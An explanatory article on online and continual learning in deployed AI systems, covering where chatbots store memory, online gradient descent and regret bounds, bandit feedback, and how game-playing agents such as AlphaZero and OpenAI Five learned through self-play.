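# Online learning in deployed AI systems and the predictability of systems that update themselves

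## What limited memory means and where a system keeps its experience

Online learning is a method of machine learning in which a model changes step by step as data arrive, instead of training once on a fixed dataset. Continual learning is the broader aim of having a system acquire new knowledge or skills over time while keeping earlier ones. Both matter for AI products because a system that keeps learning after release can stop behaving like the one its developer tested. Some products have an ongoing process that turns everyday use into new training. Others, including the best-known chatbots, appear to remember their users but change only when the developer ships a new version. These systems differ in where they keep what they have taken in, which can't be inferred from the common label "limited memory".

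### Models, weights and versions

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Most current models are neural networks, which are large webs of simple units. Each connection between two units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit influences the other. Large models have billions of weights. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* (November 2026) gives -0.180, -0.080 and 0.191 as examples, and even a specialist would struggle to tell from such numbers what a model does.

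Training sets the weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from January 2026, describes how the weights start out as random numbers and how training adjusts them little by little until the network responds usefully. Developers of large language models, the text-producing models behind ChatGPT and Claude, often add further rounds in which they use human ratings of answers to adjust the weights towards acceptable behaviour. They finish this work before deployment, when users get access.

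During training, the developer saves checkpoints, each a copy of all the weights at one moment, and eventually deploys one. If its weights stay the same while people use it, it is a frozen model. A frozen model can still answer the same question differently from one day to the next, because most chatbots pick their words partly at random and the text that reaches the model along with the question varies.

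### Two meanings of "limited memory"

The term "limited memory" comes from a typology that Arend Hintze, a researcher at Michigan State University, wrote for general readers. *The four types of AI* (2016) sorts AI systems into reactive machines, limited memory, theory of mind and self-awareness. Reactive machines form no memories. Hintze's example was Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, which chose its moves almost entirely from the current board position. Such a machine always behaves the same way in the same situation, and Hintze considered that a reason to trust it. The two higher types, systems that represent the thoughts of others and systems that represent themselves, were still aspirations.

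Hintze's example of a limited-memory system is the self-driving car. A car cannot tell another vehicle's speed and direction from a single instant, so it has to follow objects over time. It adds these observations to a preprogrammed picture of lane markings, traffic lights and curves, and uses them when it decides whether to change lanes. Hintze calls the observations "only transient" and says the car does not save them in a "library of experience it can learn from", as a human driver does over the years. By his definition, a limited-memory system uses observations from the recent past but learns nothing lasting from them.

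Later industry usage extended the term to cover lasting learning as well, including training during development. In *4 Types of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), on the blog of the software company BMC, Jonathan Johnson defined limited memory as the ability to store previous data or predictions and use them to predict better. He wrote that it "works in two ways", either when a team continuously trains a model on new data or when engineers build the surrounding environment so that it retrains and renews models automatically from their use. The 2024 edition, *Types of AI with Examples*, keeps both halves of the definition. Johnson also held that every machine-learning model needs limited memory during development but can then be deployed as a reactive machine.

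Johnson's label covers two ways of updating a system, which differ in whether people decide on each change. In a developer-initiated update, people decide to train, test and release a new version, so someone can examine the change before it reaches users. In automatic self-updating, a standing process changes the deployed system from its own use, and whether a change is examined depends on the checks that engineers built into the process beforehand.

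Other guides use "limited memory" inconsistently. IBM's *Understanding the different types of artificial intelligence* agrees with Hintze that these systems have no long-term library of experience, but adds that they can improve as they train on more data, and lists ChatGPT as an example. Built In's *7 Types of Artificial Intelligence* describes limited memory as storing knowledge and using it to learn and train for future tasks, which is close to the opposite of what Hintze wrote. The examples are also inconsistent. Johnson and IBM both classify Netflix's recommendations as reactive machines, although IBM says the recommendations are based on collected viewing histories, and game-playing agents appear in both categories. A buyer or regulator cannot tell from the term "limited memory" alone whether a product's weights ever change.

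### Context, external store and weights

A more useful classification is based on what changes when a system adapts. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about how to test such systems, distinguishes three levels of continual learning on this basis.

In-context learning uses the text given to the model: the conversation so far, any documents the user has attached, and the developer's instructions. Information accumulates from turn to turn but does not carry over when the session ends. The amount of text is limited, though several companies' models accept one to two million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, according to Transformer. To avoid reprocessing the whole text at every step, the software stores intermediate results in a key-value cache. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory mechanisms,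 classes this cache as short-term or session-level memory even though it is internal to the model.

In storage-based learning, the system's weights stay fixed, but it can write to an external store, such as a database or a set of files, and read from it in later sessions. Usually, software searches the store for passages relevant to the current request and adds them to the context, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The store can also hold instructions for carrying out a task, so an assistant may get better at the task without further training.

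In parameter-based learning the system's parameters, chiefly its weights, change after deployment in response to experience, and the change persists across sessions.

The system's output is *y* = *f*(*x*, *c*, *m*; *θ*), where *x* is the user's latest message, *c* is the earlier context, *m* is whatever the software has fetched from the store, and *θ* is the weights. Chatting changes *c*, and saving a note changes what can appear as *m*. Only training or directly editing the weights changes *θ*, and with it the function that handles every other input.

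Pacchiardi and colleagues call a system "frozen" only if it does not adapt across turns or sessions, so that its distribution of outputs is the same for all users at all times. A system can contain a frozen model without meeting this condition. For example, a chatbot with a memory feature contains a frozen model but may give two people different answers to the same question because of what its memory store holds about them.

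Sources disagree on whether a change in a system's memory store counts as learning. Transformer's explainer reserves the term for updates to a model's weights, and compares a chatbot with a database to a man with amnesia checking his notes. Research usage has been moving towards a broader definition. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces a shift from methods centred on weights to adaptation of the whole system, including its memory and its library of skills. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but the broader usage is safer for anyone who has to vouch for a product, because changes in the store can alter behaviour while the weights stay fixed.

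An engineer can test where an improvement is stored. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, suggests clearing the context, removing stored records or restoring earlier weights, and checking after each step whether the improvement is still there. If it remains after the context and stored records are cleared, it is most likely in the weights, though it could also be in a store that the engineer overlooked.

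### One correction in three places

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how long a hiking trail is, gets an answer in miles, and types "use metric units".

At first the correction exists only in the context. The software passes it to the model along with each later message, and the model answers in kilometres for as long as the correction stays within the context window. It doesn't affect other users' conversations, and a new chat starts without it. But the provider usually keeps the old transcript in the user's history, and other features may read it. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page current in October 2026, ChatGPT can draw on past conversations if the user has turned on the relevant setting. A user who wants the correction to end with the conversation has to open a temporary chat, which neither creates nor updates memories.

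If the chatbot writes the preference to its external store, the preference carries over into later conversations until somebody removes it. It still applies only to that user's account, and sometimes only to part of it. Anthropic, for example, gives each project in Claude a separate memory space. OpenAI stores saved memories separately from chats, so a user who deletes a chat may leave the memory in place. To remove the information fully, the user must delete the saved memory, the chat in which it first appeared and any other source that contains it. OpenAI may still keep logs of the deleted memory for up to 30 days afterward. The option "Don't mention this again" makes references to the information less frequent but doesn't delete any of its sources.

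Claude now works in a similar way. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a memory made up of topics, which the user can read, edit or delete one by one. An edit applies to all later conversations. Deleting a conversation does not remove the entries that came from it. In Anthropic's older design, deleting a conversation also removed what memory held from it, because the company tied the summary of a user's chats to the chats themselves. Whether a note outlives its source is therefore a product decision.

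A system that has stored a user's preference for kilometres may still not use them. The software has to retrieve the note, and the model has to act on it. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* cites OpenAI's figures, in which "preference adherence" rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026. OpenAI was measuring its own product, but even by these figures the system falls well short of always following stored preferences.

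The correction can affect the model's weights only if the developer trains on it. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models when the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. By default, it does not train on content from business and education workspaces. One remark among millions would probably have no noticeable effect. But if many users make the same complaint, training could change the default units for everyone who uses the next version, including people who prefer miles. The change would last at least as long as that version stays in service.

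An update to a model's weights does not have to apply to every user. A developer can freeze the main model and train a small set of extra weights, called a low-rank adapter, which takes up about as much memory as a short phone video. In principle, each user could have their own. *Route to Remember* (2026) explores a related design that adds personal memory on top of weights that hold common knowledge. In its experiments, memory kept in weights worked well for recent material, but facts were lost as they aged, and the system could not detect when a fact had never been recorded. The proposed remedy is to generate an answer from the weights and then check it against a text store.

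Experience is hardest to delete when it is stored in a model's weights, because there is no entry to remove. Anthropic explains in its guidance on privacy requests that models do not store text like a database. Claude users can keep material out of future training by withdrawing permission or deleting a chat, but Anthropic's privacy pages acknowledge that it remains in training runs already in progress and in models already trained. To remove a learned habit, the developer could train the model further to counteract it, try to edit the weights directly, or go back to an earlier checkpoint and lose everything the model has gained since. *Learning to Remember* says memory inside the model is often less transparent than an outside store and harder to edit safely.

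### Where deployed language models stood in late 2026

Most large language models in public use are frozen between versions. Transformer stated this of frontier models in January 2026, and Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?*, an opinion column from October, similarly said that a model does not absorb remembered preferences into its weights. *Self-Keyed In-Parameter Memorization for External Memory-Free Dialogue Recall in Frozen Language Models* (2026), which tries to change this, starts from the observation that language models keep a dialogue in a cache or an external store and not in their parameters. This evidence does not come from inspecting the companies' servers, but it agrees with their help pages, which present memory as records that a user can view and remove.

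Those records are now common. Anthropic extended persistent memory to all Claude users, free and paid, in March 2026, according to Syracuse University's *Claude has a memory. Here's how to use it*. It is on by default for personal plans, and now also for members of most organisations created since 31 October 2026. The typical user of such a product therefore uses a model with fixed weights and a changing file of notes.

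Developers have a practical reason to keep a model's weights fixed. "If it worked yesterday, it should work today," said Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*. He saw a problem for security and consistency if a model kept learning, because it might behave differently for different users.

Most of the exceptions among language models are research projects. In October 2026 Google researchers described a "sleep" phase in which a model stops taking input and moves what it learned during use into its long-term weights. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* treats the method as one that has not shipped but might. A month later Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues reported in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) that a 27-billion-weight model had edited some of its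 own weights without training. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) found no independent replication and noted that the evidence covers one model family. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. The researchers want a person to approve every model made this way.

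## How a model learns from one example at a time

A system whose weights change during use needs a rule for updating them after each new observation. Online learning theory studies such rules in a simple game played in rounds. In each round, the learner makes a prediction with its current model, observes the outcome, incurs a loss (a number that measures how wrong the prediction was) and updates the model. The loss from every round counts toward the learner's performance, because there is no separate training period.

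Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) starts from a small version of this game. An adversary picks a number between 0 and 1, the player guesses it, and the player's loss is the squared difference between the two. The player assumes nothing about how the adversary picks the numbers, and the adversary may well pick them to make the player lose. Hazan's textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) uses spam filtering as a practical example. Spammers write their messages to get past the filter, so future mail may not resemble past mail.

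### The update rule and the order of the data

The simplest general rule is online gradient descent:

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − *η* ∇*ℓ*ₜ(*w*ₜ)

Here *w*ₜ is the model's weights in round *t*, and *ℓ*ₜ is the loss on that round's example as a function of the weights. The gradient, ∇*ℓ*ₜ(*w*ₜ), gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. Subtracting the gradient moves the weights towards lower loss, and the step size *η*, or learning rate, sets how far they move. If a step leads outside the permitted range, the algorithm moves the weights to the nearest permitted point.

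Suppose a model has a single weight *w*, which is also its prediction, and its loss is ½(*w* − *y*)², where *y* is the outcome. The gradient is *w* − *y*, so with a learning rate of *η* = 0.5, each update moves the weight halfway to the latest outcome. If the weight starts at 0 and the outcomes are 1 and then 0, the weight goes to 0.5 and then to 0.25. If the 0 comes first, the weight stays at 0 and then goes to 0.5. The order of the two examples therefore changes the model's next prediction.

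Batch training on a fixed dataset would avoid this problem here, because it looks for the weight with the lowest total loss over both examples, which is 0.5 in either order. In practice, developers of large models also train in small steps, using a few examples at a time, and the update formula is much the same. But an online learner has to take examples in the order they arrive, whereas stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for a fixed dataset, draws them at random, so that each step is right on average for the whole dataset. Stochastic gradient descent can also go over the data many times, and nobody uses the model until training is over.

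The step size determines how much the order matters. With *η* = 0.5, an outcome contributes half of the new weight, a quarter after the next update, and less than 0.05% after ten more. If the step shrinks as 1/*t* (1, then ½, then ⅓), the weight is always the plain average of the outcomes so far, and both orders end at 0.5, as in batch training. But each new outcome then has less effect, and after a thousand rounds it can shift the weight by only about a thousandth. A developer who wants the system to stay responsive has to keep the steps large, which gives the most recent users a disproportionate influence on what the next user gets.

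### Regret

An adversary can always make the total loss large, for instance by choosing outcomes at random, so total loss is a poor measure of how well an algorithm learns. The usual measure is regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best single fixed model chosen in hindsight:

Regret(*T*) = Σ *ℓ*ₜ(*w*ₜ) − min over *w* of Σ *ℓ*ₜ(*w*), with both sums running over rounds 1 to *T*

In the two-round example, the best fixed model is *w* = 0.5, with a total loss of 0.25. The learner that received the 1 first had a total loss of 0.625, so its regret is 0.375. The learner that received the 0 first had a total loss of 0.5, so its regret is 0.25.

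Zinkevich (2003), in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, proved that the regret of online gradient descent grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, however the outcomes come about. The result has conditions, which Kim (2022) lists in a set of slides on the proof. The main ones are that each loss is a convex function of the weights, that the permitted weights form a convex set of limited size, and that the gradients never exceed some fixed size. Convex means bowl-shaped, in the sense that a straight line between two points on the graph never passes below the graph. If *D* is the largest distance between two permitted sets of weights and *G* is the largest size of a gradient, then steps of *D*/(*G*√*t*) give, in the form that *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* uses,

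Regret(*T*) ≤ (3/2) *G D* √*T*

The proof compares the learner with any fixed model *u* chosen in hindsight. Because the losses are convex, whenever the learner's loss exceeds *u*'s, the downhill direction points at least partly towards *u*. The step then brings the weights closer to *u*, apart from some overshoot, and a larger excess loss brings them closer still. The weights can move away from *u* only through overshoot or in rounds where the learner does better than *u*. Because the weights start at most *D* from *u*, the learner cannot keep losing much more than *u*. Shorter steps reduce the overshoot but bring the weights towards *u* more slowly. Steps that shrink as 1/√*t* balance these two effects, and each contributes a total of order √*T* to the excess loss over *T* rounds.

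If total regret over *T* rounds is of order √*T*, the average per round is of order 1/√*T*, which goes to zero as *T* grows. In the one-weight example with predictions between 0 and 1, *D* and *G* are both 1. The bound on total regret is 15 after 100 rounds and 150 after 10,000, so the bound on the average falls from 0.15 to 0.015. No algorithm can beat the √*T* rate in the worst case. But if the loss curves upwards everywhere, as the squared loss does, then with steps of 1/*t* the regret grows only with the logarithm of *T*, and the bound after 10,000 rounds is about 5.

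These results require the step size to shrink. Suppose the one-weight learner keeps *η* at 0.5 and the outcomes alternate between 1 and 0. Its predictions soon alternate between one third before each 1 and two thirds before each 0. From then on, it loses about 0.097 more per round than a model fixed at 0.5. So the guarantee doesn't cover a system that always moves quickly towards its latest example, even on a problem this easy.

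### What a regret bound leaves open

A bound on regret limits the total over all rounds, but not the error on any one input at any one time. In the one-weight game, the worst possible loss in a round is 0.5, so a total regret of 150 over 10,000 rounds allows 300 rounds in which the learner is as wrong as possible while the best fixed model is exactly right. The bound does not determine which rounds those are. If one question in a thousand concerns a rare drug interaction, a learner could get every one of those questions wrong and stay well within the bound.

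Low regret also does not determine which model the learner ends up with. Two models can have almost the same total loss on everything seen so far and still give opposite answers to a new input. The regret bound only compares the learner with the best fixed model available, so if that model is bad, a learner with vanishing regret may be just as bad.

Low regret also doesn't guarantee good results when the system influences its own data. The bound still holds, but it applies to a comparison with fixed models on the outcomes that actually occurred. If a recommender has gradually taught its users to click on junk, the fixed models are judged on those clicks, not on the clicks users would have made with a different recommender. The recommender can therefore have low regret even if everyone would have been better off without those clicks.

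The biggest limitation of Zinkevich's theorem for current AI systems is that it assumes a convex loss. A deep neural network's loss is not a convex function of its weights. It has many valleys and ridges, and the downhill direction at one point may lead away from the best weights elsewhere, so the central step of the proof fails. Gradient descent can still work on neural networks, and developers use it to train nearly all of them. But the theorem does not guarantee what happens when a deployed network takes another step on a new user's data.

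### When the world changes

Even in the convex case, a single fixed model may be the wrong comparison. Suppose the outcome is 1 for a thousand rounds and 0 for the next thousand. The best fixed model predicts 0.5, so it is off by 0.5 in every round and has a total loss of 250. The learner that predicts the average of past outcomes has a total loss of about 250.7, so its regret is under 1, which is excellent by that measure. Yet its predictions stay near 1 just after the change and fall only to 0.5 after a thousand zeros. The learner with a constant step of 0.5 gets within 0.01 of the new value after seven zeros, and its total loss is about 1.3, which gives it a regret of about −249.

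Dynamic regret sets a tougher comparison by replacing the single fixed model with a comparator that may change from round to round. In the strictest version, the comparator is the best model for each round. *Online Learning with Continuous Variations* (2019) gives the formula and points out that dynamic regret is never smaller than ordinary regret, so it is harder to keep low. In the example, the moving comparator predicts 1 and then 0 and loses nothing, so dynamic regret is about 250.7 for the averaging learner and 1.3 for the learner with the constant step. These figures reflect how useful the two learners would be far better than ordinary regret does.

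No algorithm can keep dynamic regret low for every sequence of outcomes. If the outcomes are coin flips, a comparator that knows each flip loses nothing, while the best any learner can do is guess 0.5 and lose an eighth of a point every round. Researchers therefore bound dynamic regret in terms of *C*, the total distance the comparator moves. For online gradient descent, the bound is of order √*T* × (1 + *C*), which is informative if the world changes rarely or slowly but worthless if it changes substantially all the time. A developer who relies on such a bound is in effect forecasting how much the incoming data will drift, and that forecast cannot be derived from the mathematics.

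### Learning only from the action taken

In the number game, the learner sees the outcome, so it can calculate how wrong every other guess would have been. Many deployed systems get much less information. A website that shows one advertisement can record whether the visitor clicked on it, but not whether they would have clicked on a different one. This is called bandit feedback, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, because a gambler finds out what a machine pays only by playing it.

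In a foreword to Orabona's *Online Learning*, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi illustrates the difference between full and bandit feedback with a learner that has to choose among ten labels. Under full feedback, the learner receives the correct label each time. Under bandit feedback, it receives only a signal that shows whether its choice was correct, so a mistake still leaves nine possible labels. He also mentions an intermediate case, a spam filter that gets user feedback only on the emails that reach the inbox. Such a filter can correct itself when it lets spam through, but if it starts blocking messages from someone's doctor, it may never receive the feedback it needs to correct that mistake.

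The update rule has to change too, because the learner can no longer calculate the gradient. Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan (2004), in *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting*, showed how to do gradient descent without it. The learner tries a randomly chosen point close to the current weights and estimates the slope from the loss there. In the one-weight model, with *w* = 0.5 and a true outcome of 1, the gradient is −0.5. The learner tries either 0.6 or 0.4, with equal probability. The loss is 0.08 at 0.6 and 0.18 at 0.4. Dividing the loss by the shift, +0.1 or −0.1, gives an estimate of +0.8 or −1.8. The two estimates average exactly −0.5, but each is far off on its own, and the first has the wrong sign, so it would push the weight away from the right answer.

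Bandit learners therefore need more data and smaller steps. They also have to experiment, so some users of a deployed product get an option that the system does not currently rate as the best. The resulting model depends on the learner's random choices as well as on the data and their order, so two copies of a system that face identical users can end up with different models.

Learning gets harder as the number of adjustable quantities grows. Kleinberg's *Nearly Tight Bounds for the Continuum-Armed Bandit Problem* gives a simple worst case, in which the loss is the same everywhere except in one region of the space of options, defined by whether each quantity is positive or negative. With 30 quantities there are about a billion such regions, and a learner that receives only the loss for its own choice can do little except try them. Practical methods, such as the policy gradient, avoid this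 by assuming more about the problem. Developers use the policy gradient to train language models on scores for the models' own answers.

### Online updates inside a language model

In the preprint *LARC*, Zou and Donz (2026) tried online gradient descent inside a language model and measured the effect of individual updates. They froze a model of about one billion weights and added a small trainable part in front of its main layers. This part consists of two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, with 12,288 entries in total. Together, the tables correct the model's internal representation of the text. The researchers trained the entries in advance to give them a starting state. During use, each batch of feedback changed a private copy of the entries by one step of gradient descent, and a reset restored the starting state.

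The updates helped in a first, small test. The model had to choose among four short programs and received two updates based on how each program did on a few examples. Compared with a reset, keeping the updates lowered the expected error by 24.65 percentage points with one way of training the starting state and by 36.65 points with another. However, a rule that picked the program with the fewest errors on the examples was wrong less than 1% of the time, so the task hardly needed a neural network.

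The second test was closer to deployment. The model had to predict whether automated software checks for two public projects, NumPy and pandas, would end in success, failure, cancellation or something else. It took 3,321 jobs in the order they started and received each result only after the job finished. Zou and Donz scored the predicted probabilities on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The average loss was 0.1808 with updates and 0.1274 without them, so updating made the predictions worse. The feedback still carried information, because updating on scrambled labels raised the loss to 0.3305.

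The best result, 0.1024, came from a mixture of four simple statistical predictors, which also learned online. After each outcome, it shifted weight from the predictors that had done badly to those that had done well, using Hedge, a method with its own regret bound. So it was possible to learn from the jobs as they came in, and the problem was the gradient updates to the neural network.

Zou and Donz then looked at the first batch of feedback from pandas, which covered eight jobs. Updating the model on this batch raised its loss on those same jobs in all three training runs, which had different random starting points. The loss rose from 0.51 to 3.01, from 2.50 to 2.84 and from 0.72 to 1.35. One would expect an update to improve the model at least on the examples that produced it, even if it made other things worse.

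A step that is too long can have this effect. The gradient gives the slope of the loss at the current weights, and a long step can go past the minimum to a point where the loss is higher. In the one-weight example, this happens with any step size above 2. If the weight is 0 and the example is 1, a step size of *η* = 3 moves the weight to 3 and raises the loss from 0.5 to 2. When Zou and Donz cut the update to a tenth of its size, the loss on those eight jobs fell in two of the three runs, to 0.10 and 0.14, but still rose in the third, to 2.81. The third run's original update was by far the largest, so a tenth of it may still have been too much, but they did not separate the effect of step size from the effects of the model's curvature and rounding in the arithmetic.

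Updating made the model's predictions worse on average, and shorter steps did not fix this. Over the first 736 jobs, the average loss was 0.2967 with full updates, 0.3204 with updates a tenth of the size and 0.2097 with no updates. Shorter steps clearly helped in one run, clearly hurt in another and made almost no difference in the third. On average, the model fitted the incoming feedback better with shorter steps but predicted later jobs worse. The order in which the results arrived may be part of the explanation. The first two updates used eight and then three results, all "other", but the 37 jobs that started right after those updates ended in 24 successes and 13 cancellations. Zou and Donz consider delay and an unrepresentative mix of results plausible causes, but have not tested them separately.

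These results do not contradict the regret theorem, because the losses were not convex, the step size stayed constant and the feedback came late. The study is also narrow, with one small model and three training runs. A single NumPy code change accounts for half of the main score, although the methods rank the same under other weightings. The study still shows that the update formula alone does not guarantee improvement, even on the example the model has just seen.

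The preprint also proves that two models can give the same answers before an update and different answers after it, even when both learn from the same example. In the simplest case, *A* and *B* are single numbers and only their product affects the output. One model has *A* = 1 and *B* = 0, and another has *A* = 2 and *B* = 0. Both products are 0, so the models give the same answer to every input. After one gradient step on the same example, with a loss equal to the product, the first model's product is −*η* and the second's is −4*η*. A tester who compares only their answers before the update cannot tell the models apart.

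## How game-playing agents learn, and when they stop

Game-playing programs are among the best-documented systems that improve through their own experience. Several became stronger than any human through self-play, in which a program plays both sides of a game and trains on the results. They mostly did not learn from the famous opponents they beat in public. The developer had usually finished training before the match, and any training still running used other games.

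### From Deep Blue to TD-Gammon

Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, did not teach itself; people decided on every change to it. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes programs of its kind as a fast search through possible continuations, guided by a formula that scores each position. Grandmasters supplied the features in the formula, such as material and king safety, and developers tuned how much each feature counted. IBM's team also changed the program between games of the match, so Kasparov may have faced a slightly different machine from one game to the next.

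TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro built at IBM in the early 1990s, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network estimated a player's chance of winning from any position, and the program chose the move that led to the best-rated position. Such a network is hard to train because the result comes only at the end of the game, after dozens of moves, and does not show which of them were good.

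Temporal-difference learning gets around this by using each new estimate to correct the ones before it:

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ + *η* (*V*ₜ₊₁ − *V*ₜ) Σ *λ*^(*t*−*k*) ∇*V*ₖ, with the sum running over positions *k* = 1 to *t*

Here *V*ₜ is the network's estimate at step *t*, and *η* is the learning rate, as before. The difference *V*ₜ₊₁ − *V*ₜ is the change in the estimate after one more move. At the end of the game, the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) replaces *V*ₜ₊₁. The gradient ∇*V*ₖ is the direction to move the weights to raise the estimate for position *k*. The number *λ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much of each correction reaches earlier positions.

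Suppose the network rates three successive positions at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6, and the player then wins, which counts as 1. With *λ* = 0, each estimate moves only towards the next one, and the last moves towards the result, so the corrections are +0.2, −0.1 and +0.4, each multiplied by the learning rate. With *λ* = 1, each correction also includes all later changes in full, so the corrections become +0.5, +0.3 and +0.4, the distances from each estimate to the result. A small *λ* makes each correction depend less on the luck of one game, but early estimates become accurate only after later ones have.

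TD-Gammon's weights changed after every move during self-play training, so this was online learning in the strict sense. The regret theorem does not cover the method, because the network's loss is not convex and the target of each correction comes from the same weights that the correction changes. The method still brought TD-Gammon to master level. The versions that played human experts had already completed their self-play training.

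### AlphaGo and the 55% test

DeepMind's AlphaGo program learned the board game Go by imitating human games and then by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. DeepMind trained AlphaGo before the match, and training it on the five match games as well would hardly have changed it. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, trained on 4,096 positions at each of its 700,000 training steps. Five games of Go, at around 150 moves each, contain about 750 positions, less than a fifth of the number AlphaZero used in one step.

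AlphaZero and its immediate predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games at all. They started from random weights and the rules. For each position the network gives a probability for every move, **p**, and an estimate of the final result, *v*. A search then plays out many possible continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly, and produces a second set of probabilities, **π**, based on how often it explored each move. The program plays from **π** until the game ends with a result *z*, which in AlphaZero is +1, 0 or −1. Training then reduces the loss

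*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first term pushes the estimate towards the actual result, and the second pushes the network's move probabilities, **p**, towards those of the search, **π**. The third discourages large weights. Because the search looks ahead, **π** is usually better than **p**, so the network learns to pick, without searching, moves that previously required a search. The next search then uses the improved network.

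The two programs differed in which network produced the training games. AlphaGo Zero used the best network so far. After each round of training, the new network played a series of games against the best one and replaced it only if it won 55% of them. The margin above 50% makes it less likely that a network wins by luck. Over 400 games, for example, a network no better than the old one would still reach 55% about one time in 40.

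AlphaZero didn't use AlphaGo Zero's 55% test. DeepMind kept a single network, updated it continually and generated each new game with the latest weights. Silver and colleagues report that it passed the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training, and after eight hours it passed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. It also won 60 of 100 Go games against a copy of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the 55% test, because the programs differed in other ways and AlphaGo Zero eventually trained for far longer. But it shows that continual updating can work without the test, at least in these games.

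DeepMind could safely drop it. If an update made the network worse, the only harm was some poorer training games, and DeepMind used "fully trained" copies for the matches. A company that gives customers the newest weights straight away exposes them to any bad update.

DeepMind also trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each of its three games. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. AlphaZero's training procedure was general, but no single network it produced could play all three games well.

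### OpenAI Five and ten months of training

OpenAI Five is the closest of these agents to a system that never stops learning. It played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. The agent makes about 20,000 decisions in a game, which lasts about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a single training run from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. According to OpenAI, the agent played about 45,000 years of games against itself in ten months.

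During training, some machines played games while others used those games to update the model's weights. The playing machines picked up the newest weights about once a minute, which kept the training data close to on-policy, meaning produced by the same version of the model that is being trained. At first OpenAI had each machine finish a whole game before sending it in, so the data could be thousands of updates old. Berner and colleagues found that updates based on such old data were often useless or harmful. In a later experiment, a lag of about eight versions, or a few minutes, slowed learning substantially. Reusing the same data two or three times halved the speed of learning.

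Valve, the game's publisher, kept releasing new versions with new items and abilities. OpenAI also changed the network, which grew from 43 million weights to about 159 million. Retraining from scratch after each change would have taken too long, so the team developed what it called surgery, a set of methods for transferring the old network's skill to a new one. In the simplest case, the new network must give the same action probabilities as the old one for every possible observation. For example, when OpenAI added units to a layer, it gave them random incoming weights but set their outgoing weights to zero, so the units had no effect until training changed those zeros.

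The old and the enlarged network could play identically at this point and still differ after a single update on the same data, as in Zou and Donz's proof.

OpenAI performed more than twenty successful surgeries on the agent. One of the last game updates came eight days before its match against OG, the reigning world champions, which it won 2–0 on 13 April 2019. To measure how the surgeries had affected the agent's skill, Berner and colleagues trained a second agent from scratch on the final version of the game. Training took two months and about a fifth of the computing power used for the original, and the new agent won over 98% of its games against the old one. The original had levelled off below the skill that training from scratch could reach. The comparison somewhat favours the second agent, which used settings that OpenAI had spent ten months working out, but it still shows that a repeatedly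 updated system can end up worse than one trained from scratch.

The order of training mattered in at least one other way. In the second run, an item called the Divine Rapier could set off a feedback loop in which the agents used it more and got worse. This never happened in the original run. OpenAI introduced the item late in that run, after switching the agents fully to team rewards, and Berner and colleagues suspect that this timing protected them.

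From 18 to 21 April, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five in an event called the Arena, to find out whether people could beat it reliably with unusual strategies, as they had with OpenAI's earlier one-against-one bot. OpenAI Five won 7,215 of 7,257 competitive games, or 99.4%, but the human team abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, sometimes before play had started. Without those, it won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%. GamesBeat reported this lower number of wins. Only 29 of 3,193 teams beat the agent, but some did so more than once, so it probably had weaknesses that people could exploit repeatedly.

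OpenAI stopped the training run the day after the Arena closed, so new weights may have reached the public servers during the event. Even if they did, the agent would not have learned from its opponents, because OpenAI trained it on games against itself, without any human gameplay. An opponent's trick could enter the training data only if the agent discovered it in those games.

### Strategy cycles and AlphaStar's league

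Self-play can cycle through strategies without improving, as rock-paper-scissors shows. Suppose the current agent always plays rock. Training against it produces an agent that always plays paper, the next one always plays scissors, and the one after that plays rock again. Each new agent beats its predecessor every time, so each would pass AlphaGo Zero's 55% test, but after three rounds the agent is back where it started. Such games are called non-transitive, meaning that A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A.

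Training against a pool of past opponents breaks the cycle. If the pool contains one rock player and one paper player, the best reply is still paper, which beats one and ties with the other. Scissors becomes the best reply only when paper players outnumber rock players by more than two to one. If each new agent trains against the whole pool and then joins it, the shares of rock, paper and scissors approach one third each, and no move is better than another against such a pool. This method is called fictitious self-play. It provably converges in this sense for any two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, provided each new agent is a best reply to the pool.

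OpenAI used a simpler version for OpenAI Five, which played 80% of its training games against its latest weights and 20% against older ones so that it would not forget how to beat strategies it no longer faced. It gradually stopped playing past versions that it kept beating.

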